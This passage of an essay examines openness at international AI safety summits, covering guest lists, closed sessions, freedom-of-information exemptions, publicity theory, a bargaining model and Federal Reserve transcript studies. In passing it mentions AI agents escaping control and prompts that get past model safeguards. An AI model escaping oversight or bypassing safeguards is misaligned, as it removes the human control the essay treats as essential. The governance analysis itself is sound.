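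They could then read the text. The French version of the presidency's website, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026), also listed a separate communiqué about the meeting. The Élysée's English text describes the discussion in a single sentence, which lists "three fundamental areas of consensus": clear regulation, quick results on matters such as incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation. The sentence does not mention any disagreement, although about 50 people took part, including rival companies and governments with very different laws.

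Press coverage did not fill this gap. Open Magazine based its account of what participants had agreed on Macron's post on X, which said that "all" of them had made commitments. Yet Scott Bessent took part for the United States, which did not sign. Bessent may have accepted the three priorities in conversation but objected to the wording, or Macron may have been counting only those who signed. A transcript or a brief statement from the US Treasury would settle the question.

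The Bridgetown summit was larger, but it is unclear who could watch it. No official programme or rule on access has come to light, although the hosts spoke to reporters at the close. In the remark Xinhua reported, Mia Mottley mentioned support for an international initiative but did not say which participants she meant or whether anybody objected.

According to Telecompaper's summary of the Finnish transport ministry's account, the main message was that people should develop AI in a human-centric and well-governed way and share its benefits more evenly. Guterres stressed a framework within a year, and Mottley stressed the freedom of every country to build and use AI. These accounts do not contradict each other. They differ in emphasis, as one would expect when politicians at the same meeting each recall what matters most at home.

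### The complaints and the hosts' answers

#### Bletchley: the open letter

Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group coordinated a letter to Rishi Sunak before the first summit, and more than 100 organisations and prominent individuals supported it. They called the summit "a closed-door event" that was too concerned with remote dangers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and union federations from several continents, among them the International Trade Union Confederation, which has 191 million members.

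The letter was mainly about inclusion, despite its phrase about closed doors. The signatories wanted seats for workers and communities that AI already affects, such as people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan. They also wanted these people to have real influence on decisions, so broadcasting every roundtable would not have satisfied the signatories.

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak based his case for the summit on AI safety. He said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, so the government was building its own expertise and had put £100 million into a new taskforce. He did not think people needed to lose sleep over existential risk, but he said the consequences would be so serious that governments should agree a first international statement about it.

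This is a good reason to hold a summit on catastrophic risk, but it does not explain who was invited. The government's cap of about 100 people partly explains it, because 28 countries, the EU and the main developers all needed places, which left no room for most of the groups behind the letter. The cap does not explain why the few civil society places went to some groups and not others. Campaigners and researchers organised the AI Fringe, a set of public events around the summit, and a People's Panel of 11 members of the public observed and discussed key events there.

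Some organisations that were admitted were also unhappy. Tennison quotes a statement in which civil society participants objected to treating "a narrow section of the AI industry" as the main experts on AI. Their attendance helped the public, because people who have heard a discussion can criticise it with more authority than people who have only read the declaration.

#### Bletchley: the guest list

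About two weeks before the summit, The Citizens, a non-profit that works on democracy and data rights, was trying to find out who would attend and exactly what they would discuss. Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* reported that, after the group had made several attempts to get an answer, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told it that "we do not confirm attendees this far in advance" and that this was normal for such summits.

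The department's answer is partly fair. Leaders decide late whether to travel, and publishing a list too early creates an embarrassing story each time somebody drops out. The government did publish a list of the governments and organisations attending shortly before the summit opened. But it could have named the companies it had invited without waiting for each to confirm who would come. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already confirmed that they would take part, according to media reports, so withholding their names protected nobody.

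The Citizens was also worried, with good reason, about the small-group meeting on the second day. The leaders held their talks on testing there, and a list of organisations could not show which organisations attended that meeting.

#### Paris: governments on their own

Konstantinos Komaitis wrote in the DFRLab commentary that civil society organisations had found it extremely difficult to get tickets to the Paris summit. He said that governments did not deal directly with outside groups on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second, and that only governments had input into the final statement. He concluded that the summit was not really multistakeholder, a term for processes in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments.

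"Behind closed doors" describes the government talks better than the second day as a whole, since anyone could watch JD Vance's speech that day. It is still awkward for the organisers that the public could watch the speeches but not the discussion of the text that about 60 states and bodies would sign.

France set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government, but their influence varied and access to the main summit was restricted, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Tennison also saw a genuine attempt to gather views from around the world. Clara Chappaz pointed out that France had invited countries from all over the world. This answers the criticism that Bletchley was a club of rich countries and AI powers, but not Komaitis's question about how much people outside government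 could do once they had arrived.

#### New Delhi: 600,000 people and one closed day

India recorded 600,000 participants at its summit, compared with over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). It was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation. But on the fourth day, when the heads of the major technology companies were there, the organisers kept civil society organisations out of the main discussions. Hickok and colleagues add that Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke that day and that heads of state also attended.

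Tennison was more critical of the same day, writing that most attendees could not get into the programme, that it left no time for dialogue or dissent, and that the organisers had brought in students to raise attendance. The 600,000 figure probably includes many visitors to the AI exhibition, since an average of 120,000 people a day is far more than the policy sessions could hold. It is an impressive measure of public interest in AI, but close to useless as a measure of access to the intergovernmental talks.

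India's answer is that it opened other parts of the process. Before the summit, the government created working groups, whose results are on the IndiaAI website, and accredited events run by outside groups. It also put civil society sessions in the main programme. One side event, which Hickok and colleagues helped to organise, drew over 400 people from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups. Roadside banners carried the summit slogan, "AI stands for All Inclusive". The organisers' reason for the exclusion on the fourth day is less clear. The obvious explanation is security for visiting leaders, which would justify searching people or limiting numbers, but would not by itself justify admitting the company heads and keeping out the campaigners.

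The timetable also kept some people away. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, pointed out that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She said this on the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day.

Outsiders recorded some of the smaller sessions well. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) gives a summary, key points and a list of speakers for a one-hour session organised by AI Safety Connect, which brings policymakers, companies and academics together at the summits. Readers can therefore find out what Stuart Russell said there more easily than what governments said to each other about the Delhi Declaration.

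Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but seldom let it help set the agenda or make decisions. They propose "mingled tracks", in which officials, companies and campaigners discuss the same questions in the same room. That would considerably improve inclusion but not necessarily openness, because a mingled session can still be closed. For people who will never attend a summit, a published summary of each session would probably help more.

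Tennison now thinks Bletchley came closest of all the summits to concrete government commitments with real requirements for companies, which is surprising given her organisation's part in the 2023 letter. She also credits it with bringing advocates of AI face to face with their critics. Bletchley was the smallest summit and drew the loudest complaints about access, but it may have given its few critics a better hearing than the summit with 600,000 participants did.

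### Freedom of information requests

The Citizens' enquiries appear to have been press enquiries, which a department can answer as it likes. Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, officials must normally reply to a request within 20 working days and give a legal reason for anything they withhold. But the answer to a request sent on 16 October 2023, when the summit programme came out, would not have been due until 13 November, eleven days after the summit ended. A request about the Élysée meeting would have helped even less, because there was only three days' notice and French authorities have a month to reply.

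It is not established what requests about the AI summits have produced, or which exemptions officials have used to refuse them. The British exemptions most likely to matter are these:

| Section of the Act | What it protects | Summit papers it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Relations with other states, and information they supplied in confidence | Foreign comments on a draft; notes of leaders' talks |
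| 35 | The making of government policy | Advice to ministers on whom to invite or what to propose |
| 40 | Personal data | Names of junior officials on a guest list |
| 43 | Commercial interests | A company's account of its unreleased models |

Sections 27, 35 and 43 are subject to a public interest test, so officials may withhold information only if the public interest in doing so outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Suppose somebody asks for drafts of the Bletchley Declaration. An early British draft would probably fall under section 35, which is harder to rely on once a policy is settled. A later draft with China's changes marked on it would fall under section 27, and officials could argue that releasing it would make Chinese diplomats less frank next time. The requester could complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, but would probably have to wait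 until well after the next summit for a decision. The final guest list should be much easier to get, or at least the names of the ministers and chief executives on it.

Other hosts' laws have similar limits. French law lets authorities withhold documents whose release would harm the conduct of foreign policy. India's Right to Information Act exempts information that would harm relations with foreign states if released, or that foreign governments gave in confidence. Only Indian citizens may use the Act, so a Kenyan researcher who wants New Delhi's records would need an Indian colleague to request them. The UN Secretariat, which co-hosted Bridgetown, is not subject to any country's freedom of information law.

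Requesters can also ask the visiting governments, since each delegation takes its own notes. Anyone may request American records from the US State Department, although the exemptions for classified material and internal deliberation are broad. If every government refuses, requesters can only wait for the archives. British departments normally have to transfer historical records to the archives by the time the records are 20 years old, so Bletchley papers withheld now could begin to appear in about 2043.

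## Whether closed sessions stop citizens verifying progress

Critics of closed AI summits usually complain both that the public cannot hear the talks and that it cannot tell whether they are making anyone safer. Not knowing whether a catastrophic risk is under control would be far worse than the frustration of being unable to listen. The critics tend to assume that closed doors cause both problems.

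No single critic has set out the whole argument step by step. The version below is a reconstruction from what several of them have written:

1. People who bear a catastrophic risk are entitled to check how governments and companies manage it.
2. Checking needs evidence that does not come only from those governments and companies.
3. Closed sessions withhold that evidence.
4. So citizens cannot verify progress when summits meet behind closed doors.

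### Who holds each premise

Several groups hold a view close to the claim about entitlement. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' assemblies to be central to international AI governance, and wants everyone affected by a decision to inform it. In *AI Action Summit*, its statement on the 2025 Paris meeting, the digital rights group Access Now regretted that the summit had not centred the people who experience AI's harms. These groups are asking for a voice, which is slightly different from a right to check. For example, someone who lives below a dam can reasonably ask for the inspection report even if they had no say in where the dam was built.

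In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, which comes closer to a public right to check progress. Austin objects that nobody elected Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI.

A government that lets a company expose its citizens to a small chance of mass death owes them an account of how it is controlling that chance. It is harder to argue that the government owes the same to people in other countries, because a Kenyan cannot vote out an American president. John Stuart Mill faced a similar problem in Victorian Britain, where women could not vote. He thought voters were answerable to people without a vote as well as to each other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). By the same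 reasoning, the 28 governments at Bletchley owed an account to people in the 165 or so countries that were not there.

Few people dispute the need for independent evidence. At Bridgetown, Guterres asked for independent evaluation, Xinhua reported. The signatories of the Paris Call, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted it in principle, partly to build trust, according to the Dutch government's copy of the call. But experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that these two companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

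But this premise also weakens the argument. If a chief executive says in a televised session that the company tests every model before its staff use it, viewers still have only the chief executive's word for it. An open session lets the public hear the companies and governments directly, but it does not by itself provide independent evidence.

The fullest complaint about closed sessions concerns the US Senate rather than a summit. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" at which senators met technology executives. Neither the press nor the public could observe the forums or assess the claims made there, and the Senate released no comprehensive record. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall asking Schumer to publish the briefing materials and open future meetings. (This is Merve Hickok,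 not the Elonnai Hickok who wrote about the New Delhi summit.) Hickok and Rotenberg also point out that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 held public hearings even though its subject was national security.

They also believe that the closed meetings contributed to the failure of several AI bills. That is hard to establish, since Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and Congress often fails to pass bills that had public hearings. Their point about checking claims is stronger. If an executive says something false in public, a former employee or a rival may have evidence that contradicts it. In a private meeting, only the people present can object, and they may not know enough to do so. An open session provides no independent evidence itself, but it can help outsiders supply it.

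Alanoca and Okolo make the same complaint about summits. They want the "real talks" in Geneva in 2027 to include everyone concerned and "happen in the open".

Closed sessions would stop citizens verifying progress only if they withheld all the independent evidence, and none of this shows that they do. Much of the evidence about a model comes from tests and incident records, which others can publish even when a summit meets in private. Whether closed sessions matter depends on what citizens are trying to find out.

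### Four questions about progress

Verifying progress can mean answering any of four questions, and a broadcast is much better suited to some than to others.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Would a broadcast answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What did participants say? | Recording, transcript or detailed minutes | Yes, for the sessions it covers |
| What did they promise? | The complete text, with any side agreements | Partly, by showing what they meant |
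| Did they keep the promise? | Inspections, test records, published policies, new laws | Almost never |
| Did the risk fall? | Repeated tests of models and safeguards, incident records | No |

A broadcast of the summit may miss the most interesting part of what participants said, because officials usually settle the wording of the summit's statement beforehand. A citizen who watched the whole meeting would see ministers praise a weak paragraph but would not learn how it was weakened during drafting.

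The published text is the main evidence of what participants promised, but a recording of the session can help clarify a vague phrase. If a developer had said on camera that its promise in the Paris Call to "support" evaluation meant four weeks of access before release, a journalist could later compare that statement with what the company did. International lawyers similarly use records of treaty negotiations to interpret ambiguous clauses.

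Whether someone kept a promise usually depends on events after the meeting, so a recording of the meeting can't settle it. The next summit could ask companies to report, and broadcasting their answers would be better than nothing, but the companies would still be assessing themselves. Hickok and colleagues describe an "accountability deficit" in the series because no framework exists for tracking a summit's promises until the next one. Televising every session would not provide that framework.

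The risk is even harder to measure, because it could rise while companies kept every promise. Suppose they all test whether new models could help with biological weapons, as promised. If the models improve faster than the safeguards, the world is still in more danger at the end of the year than at the beginning. Incident counts are also ambiguous, because a rise in reports may mean that AI agents are escaping control more often or just that companies have become more honest about it.

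Citizens also can't learn much by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of one is 1% a year and that a summit's promises cut it to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the promises and about 95% with them. Because a quiet decade would be almost equally likely either way, citizens would learn very little from it about whether the promises had reduced the risk. They need evidence from before any disaster, such as whether outside testers can still get past a model's safeguards.

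### Two imagined summits

Even if a summit broadcast everything, including its drafting sessions, citizens might still be unable to verify progress. They could watch one government propose compulsory testing, two others object, and the chair suggest a compromise. But if the final text only recognised the importance of appropriate testing and encouraged developers to consider it, nobody would have to do anything by any date.

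From watching, voters in the two countries that objected know which ministers to blame, and journalists can ask those ministers for their reasons. But two years later nobody can say whether a company has broken the agreement, because it contains no commitments that a company could break. The real Paris summit of 2025 partly matched this example. Anyone could watch the main speeches, though not the government talks, and Access Now called the resulting statement "devoid of tangible action".

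A second hypothetical summit publishes no guest list and no record of the talks, but the governments and companies release their agreement afterwards. Under their agreement, from 1 June, each company will give inspectors 30 days with every new frontier model before its own staff may use it. The inspectors will test whether the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Within 60 days, they will publish the result and say whether the company gave them full access, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Neither the companies nor the governments can dismiss the inspectors or edit their reports.

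A year later, the inspectors report that seven of nine companies gave full access, one gave twelve days, and one refused. They also report that two models failed the test and that their developers fixed them before release. Citizens now know what the companies promised and which ones broke the promise, and they have some evidence about the risk, although they know nothing about what anyone said at the summit.

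Closed sessions do not necessarily stop citizens from verifying that companies have kept their promises, and open sessions do not necessarily help them do so. Verification in the strict sense depends on dates, measurable duties and inspectors. A secret summit that establishes these is clearly better for verification than an open summit without them.

However, inspectors might miss two weaknesses in the secret summit. The delegates may have agreed to an unpublished exception, such as one for models that a company builds for its government's armed forces. The report of seven compliant companies would then be accurate but misleading, because it would leave out the most dangerous models. The delegates may also have chosen a test that almost every existing model could pass. Citizens could find out that the test was easy by asking other scientists, but a hidden exception is much harder to detect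 from outside. To guard against one, the signatories would at least have to state publicly that the text was complete, and the inspectors would need the right to look for undeclared models.

The comparison also favors secrecy artificially, because the imagined secret summit produced inspectors and the open one produced nothing. Real hosts do not choose between these outcomes. The Élysée meeting was closed and still produced a text without deadlines. Private talks may make firm duties easier to agree on because delegates can make concessions without embarrassment, or they may make vague wording easier because nobody has to defend it in public. The imagined summits cannot show which effect is larger.

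### Kant and Bentham on publicity

Critics of closed meetings sometimes appeal to the principle that governments should act in public. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version in *Perpetual Peace* in 1795, writing that actions affecting other people's rights "are wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Kant argued, in a passage quoted in an older version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that if admitting to a principle would inevitably make everyone oppose it, this can only be because the principle threatens everyone with injustice.

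Kant's test applies to the principle behind an action, so it does not require officials to open every meeting. They only have to consider whether the principle could survive publicity. A police force, for example, can openly defend a policy of surprise raids while keeping the date of each raid secret. Similarly, governments could openly defend negotiating in private and then publishing everything they agree, but they could hardly defend negotiating in private so that voters do not notice them dropping the safety limits.

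The result depends heavily on how officials phrase the principle. "We sometimes keep things confidential for good reasons" passes easily, but a government could use it to justify hiding almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an authority that refuses even to confirm that a document exists. Such a refusal can be acceptable if the possible grounds for it are open to public debate and somebody checks how the authority applies them. The exemption in the Seoul commitments meets only the first of these requirements, because the companies published the grounds on which they may withhold safety information but set up no check on how they apply those grounds.

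Passing the test also proves little about the very powerful. Kant accepted that a ruler with irresistible power could announce a harsh principle without defeating his own purpose. A country that leads in AI could likewise announce that it will accept no limits on its models, and might lose nothing by doing so.

Jeremy Bentham is probably more useful to the critics than Kant, because he was interested in actual citizens watching officials. *The principle of publicity, public use of reason and social control* (Splichal, 2002) contrasts the "distrustful surveillance" that Bentham defended with Kant's idea of people reasoning together in public. Citizens who want to catch a minister weakening a text need Bentham's kind of surveillance, since a minister who is hiding something will not disclose the principle that Kant's test would examine.

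But Bentham supported the secret ballot, because an open vote could expose voters to pressure from a particular interest opposed to the public's. A delegate whose country buys its AI from a company in the room may be in a similar position to a tenant voting in front of the landlord. The public has more reason to watch the delegate, though, because a delegate uses power on behalf of others and a voter mostly does not.

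These theories don't support requiring every session to be open, or giving hosts a general licence to close them. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) argues that secrecy and transparency can complement each other, with a qualified duty to be open and a qualified permission to meet in private. That view fits summits rather well. A host who closes a session removes the public's best evidence of what participants said, and so has a stronger duty to provide evidence of what they promised and whether they kept those promises.

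### Who can check on citizens' behalf

Most citizens could not interpret a test of an AI model's dangerous biological knowledge, even with the full results. They rely on other people to inspect aircraft and medicines, and they could rely on parliaments, scientists and AI safety institutes to check summit promises. Only the people doing the checking would need to see the sensitive evidence. On this view, closed sessions would not stop citizens from verifying progress, because somebody trustworthy could verify it for them.

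Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, explains when people can sensibly monitor a representative less. Under what she calls a sanctions model, people assume that the representative's interests conflict with theirs, so they monitor closely and punish misconduct. Under a selection model, they choose someone who already shares their aims and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, then spend relatively little effort on monitoring. Selection is efficient when representatives are hard to monitor, face unpredictable decisions and have to act flexibly, conditions that largely apply to people who negotiate about frontier AI or test it.

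The condition about shared aims is the hardest to meet. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an investigation of several AI companies, said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely", meaning the race to superintelligence. This official may not accept a delay that much of the public would accept for the sake of safety.

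For AI, two more conditions seem necessary. A delegate needs enough access to find a problem and enough freedom to publish it. None of the obvious candidates is strong on everything:

- **Parliaments** can summon ministers and pass laws, and voters can remove their members. The published hearing with Clara Chappaz told outsiders that Britain had helped to prepare the Paris statement it later refused to sign. But the Senate's private forums left voters unable to judge how well their own senators had questioned the executives. Few members or their staff could test a model themselves.
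- **Scientists** on the UN panel have the expertise but no right to examine a company's models.
- **Safety institutes** have the expertise to test models, but they may depend on companies for access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. People in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models in future, while concern was also growing about how little the public knew of the American government's security framework.
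- **Industry bodies** should find access easiest to get. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before release and incident reporting. They compare it to the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin replies that self-regulation works for brokers only because a government agency oversees it, and the AI body has no such overseer.

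The British case is a particular problem for delegated checking, because a British citizen could have trusted the institute completely and still learned nothing from it about that model. The refusal did at least become public. A delegate who keeps quiet about a refusal is worse than no delegate, because the public will assume that somebody has checked.

Citizens may also need someone to check the institute, then someone to check that person, and so on without end. In practice they can stop fairly early, because an institution is easier to check than a model. They can find out who pays for the institute, who can dismiss its head, whether it reports being refused access, and whether any of its findings have embarrassed its funders. A body that has examined dozens of models over several years without publishing an unwelcome result may have had none to publish, but it has not yet earned the reputation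 that Mansbridge's selection model requires.

A good delegate can therefore tell whether companies kept a promise, and perhaps whether the risk fell, without having attended the summit. But citizens may also want to judge whether the promise was a good one.

### Test results and dropped proposals

Some defenders of closed sessions could say that this last question hardly matters. A delegate's speech cannot make a model safer, whereas a test can reveal that the model helps people build weapons. If citizens had to choose between a full recording of the Élysée discussion and independent test results for every model the signatories release, they should choose the test results.

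This is mostly right, but the usefulness of a test result depends on the standard behind it. For example, one government might propose blocking the release of any model that helps a trained biologist make a pathogen more dangerous. Other governments might object, leaving a final text that covers only help for complete novices. Inspectors could then accurately report that every model passed. Nobody outside the room would know that a stricter standard had been proposed or that several models would have failed it, so voters could not ask their minister to explain the choice.

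The public can see part of such a choice when the stronger proposal was already public. Anyone can see, for instance, that the Paris Call omits the verification systems Dario Amodei had proposed to the Security Council. But without a record of the Élysée meeting, outsiders can't tell whether he raised the idea there, or who rejected it if he did. It could have been a government, a rival company, or even the hosts, if they thought fewer parties would sign with it included.

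Hosts could reveal some of this without broadcasting the sessions. In later work, Jane Mansbridge distinguished transparency in process, which lets outsiders see the deliberation, from transparency in rationale, which means publishing the reasons for a decision and the facts behind them. Britain offered a little transparency in rationale when it said the 2025 Paris statement did too little on national security. The Seoul ministers have offered neither kind for their missing risk thresholds. Publishing a page on why they stopped would help, although the official reason may just be the most presentable one.

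Another partial solution is to publish vote counts without names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that lawmakers facing pressure from lobbyists might vote anonymously, provided that everyone knows how many supported each proposal. A summit could similarly publish the proposals it rejected and the number of governments for and against each. Citizens would learn that a stronger agreement had been proposed and that nine governments had opposed the stricter biological test. But they still would not know whom to hold responsible, because the count would not show whether their own government was one of the nine.

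Citizens need a record that names ministers to hold them to account for their part in closed sessions, though they don't necessarily need it on the day. A record published a year later could still reach voters before many of those ministers next stood for election, but one published after twenty years would mostly interest historians.

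## The case for confidential talks and the evidence on it

Many diplomats would object to a record of their talks even if it were published a year later. A minister who knows that voters will read her words before the next election will choose them with voters in mind, which may leave her less room to bargain. If governments agree on less as a result, the public could lose more from an open session than it gains.

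### Four reasons to close a session

The oldest reason for confidential talks is that people speak more frankly in private. Meade and Stasavage, two scholars of committee decisions, recall that James Madison thought secrecy had been critical to the success of the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution, because publicity would have made delegates reluctant to give their true opinions. At an AI summit, the head of a safety institute might want to admit that her staff cannot yet test for loss of control, but she would probably not say so on television. This justifies withholding speakers' names and exact words, but not their arguments, which the host can summarise without names. The host could publish the names once most of the speakers have changed jobs and have little to fear from an old remark.

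In *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, Warsh (2014) tried to work out how long that takes for the people who set British interest rates. They met over two days, trying out ideas on the first and explaining their decisions on the second. Warsh advised the Bank to leave the first day unrecorded and to publish a transcript of the second after five to ten years. But he also wanted it to announce the decision, the reasons and each member's vote as soon as possible. The Bank chose to publish the transcripts after eight years, according to The Independent. Eight years after an AI summit, the models that delegates discussed would be long obsolete, so a transcript would come too late for anyone to correct a mistake.

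Privacy also lets negotiators make concessions rather than demands meant mainly to impress people at home. This justifies withholding offers, drafts and fallback positions during the bargaining, but most of the justification ends when the delegates agree a text. A government that will face the same opponents next year may still not want them to know how much more it would have conceded, so it could reasonably withhold its drafts until the next summit, but not for decades.

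Some details would help attackers. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards should stay secret for as long as it works, which could be indefinitely. A description of a software flaw can be published once most users have installed the fix. Knowing only that a model failed a test would help an attacker much less, although it might show a terrorist which model to use. Delaying publication of the result for a few weeks while the company repairs the model would deal with that risk.

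Finally, companies will not share trade secrets in public. A company might tell a government when it plans to release a model, how it trained the model, or what the model can do that rivals' models cannot. A release date is secret only until the release, and a training method may lose its value within months if competitors discover it too. Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to close a summit session, because competitors are often in the room, but a much better reason for one company to meet privately with a safety institute. The Seoul commitments already let companies keep commercial secrets out of their public reports.

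None of these reasons justifies hiding a guest list or an agenda. Voters can know that a minister attended a session on biological weapons without learning what she said, what she offered, how to make a weapon or how a company trains its models. A host may need to keep travel times secret to protect leaders, but only until they have arrived. Hostile governments sometimes need to hide that they are meeting at all, as the United States and China did when Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in 1971, but that need cannot arise at a summit whose host has invited the press.

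### Stasavage's model of bargaining

In *Open-door or closed-door?*, the political scientist David Stasavage (2004) used game theory to explain the danger of posturing. He compared open-door bargaining, in which people at home can watch their negotiator, with closed-door bargaining, in which they see only the result. The people at home do not know whether their negotiator shares their aims, and she knows better than they do how much the other side will concede. If they can watch her, they will judge her loyalty by how much she demands, so she has a reason to demand too much even when she expects the other side to walk out.

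The following example is simpler than Stasavage's game, and its numbers are invented. A negotiator is trying to agree how long inspectors may test each new AI model before its release. Voters at home value a 60-day testing period at 10 points, a 30-day period at 6, and no agreement at 0. Half of all negotiators are loyal to the voters. The other half are soft and always ask for 30 days, because they want to please the AI companies.

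The other side is flexible half the time and will accept 60 days if the negotiator presses for it. The rest of the time it is stubborn. If she presses for 60 days when it is stubborn, it walks out half the time, and otherwise the talks end at 30 days. Only the negotiator knows whether the other side is flexible or stubborn.

Suppose a loyal negotiator faces a stubborn one. Pressing for 60 days would give voters a 50% chance of 6 points, or 3 points on average. Asking for 30 days would bring them 6 points for certain. If the loyal negotiator cared only about the result, she would ask for 30 days.

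But she also wants the voters' trust, which is worth 6 points to her if they are certain she is loyal and proportionately less if they are not. Of every 12 negotiators, the six soft ones will ask for 30 days, and so will the three loyal ones who face a stubborn opponent. Voters who see a negotiator ask for 30 days will therefore put the chance that she is loyal at one in three, which is worth 2 points to her. If they see her press for 60 days, they will know she is loyal.

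| Her choice against a stubborn opponent | Value of the result | Value of voters' trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open doors, press for 60 days | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Open doors, ask for 30 days | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Closed doors, press for 60 days | 3 | 4 at most | 7 at most |
| Closed doors, ask for 30 days | 6 | 2 | 8 |

In confidential talks, pressing earns her less trust because voters can't see her do it. If the talks end at 30 days, voters will think she may have been soft. Even if they take a collapse as proof that she fought for them, the trust she earns is worth only 4 points on average. So she settles in confidential talks, which gets voters 6 points on average, but presses when they are watching, which gets them 3, although she is on their side in both cases.

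Public talks also make the problem self-reinforcing. Once voters expect every loyal negotiator to press for 60 days, they will treat a request for 30 as proof of softness. Asking for 30 days then earns the negotiator no trust, and she must choose between 9 points and 6.

Confidential talks also hurt voters when a soft negotiator meets a flexible opponent. He accepts 30 days when he could have had 60, so the voters lose 4 points and cannot be sure that he let them down. If the talks had been public, they would have seen him fail to ask for 60 and could have replaced him.

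Whether open or closed talks are better depends largely on how likely the other side is to walk out. If a stubborn opponent walked out only one time in ten, voters would lose just 0.6 points from posturing, and they might happily accept that loss to find out which negotiators were soft. Defenders of closed AI summits therefore need to show that public talks would probably collapse, not just that delegates would find publicity uncomfortable.

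Other theorists have changed the assumptions and found further problems with both open and private talks. In Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, voters are unsure of their negotiator's skill instead of her loyalty, and less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when the talks are open. But Malis and Smith (2021) modelled a leader who gains at home when a foreign leader visits. If the talks are private, the leader can offer a concession in return for the visit, and the foreign power always benefits. The host of an AI summit could likewise be tempted to soften a clause so that a president will come, and the public would not know about the concession.

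### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The best evidence on candour comes from an unplanned change at the US Federal Reserve. Its Federal Open Market Committee, a group of 19 officials, meets eight times a year to set interest rates. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that nobody kept the tapes. In October 1993, pressure from Congress led most members to learn that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read it.

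The committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the public record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Members argued far more in the private meetings than outsiders could see, so there was debate that publication could suppress. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, put the rate of official dissent at 7.5%, but found a disagreement rate of about 30% in the committee's discussions of the short-term interest rate.

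In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage tested Greenspan's warning on meetings from 1989 to 1997. In these meetings, Greenspan proposed a rate, the other members responded in turn, and then they voted. Meade and Stasavage coded each response as agreement or disagreement. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, even allowing for economic conditions and inflation forecasts. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on the votes, which had always been public, and found no effect.

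The raw counts are less clear-cut. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) used the same data but counted only voting members and left out 1993.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on Greenspan's proposal | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Spoken disagreements | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |

Spoken disagreement fell by 44%, from about 15% of opinions to 8%, as Greenspan had feared. But dissenting votes fell even more steeply, although publishing the transcripts should not have affected them. Something else probably reduced disagreement in those years as well, so we can't attribute the whole fall in spoken disagreement to members holding back because of the transcripts. The decisions may have become easier, although Swank and colleagues doubt this because the economy seemed if anything less predictable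 after 1993. They suspect that Greenspan was settling disagreements before the meetings began.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked at how members spoke as well as whether they agreed. They used software to sort the words from 149 meetings into topics, then compared the four years before the 1993 change with the four years after. In the discussion of interest rates, the average member spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers after the change, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The meetings had become more like a series of prepared speeches. Some of the difference may not be real, because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and its editors could have removed short interruptions.

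To get round this, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with more experienced ones, because newcomers still have more of their reputation to make. In the opening discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, publicity led newcomers to cite more figures and cover more topics, an effect Hansen and colleagues call discipline. In the more spontaneous discussion of rates that followed, newcomers interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which is a sign of conformity.

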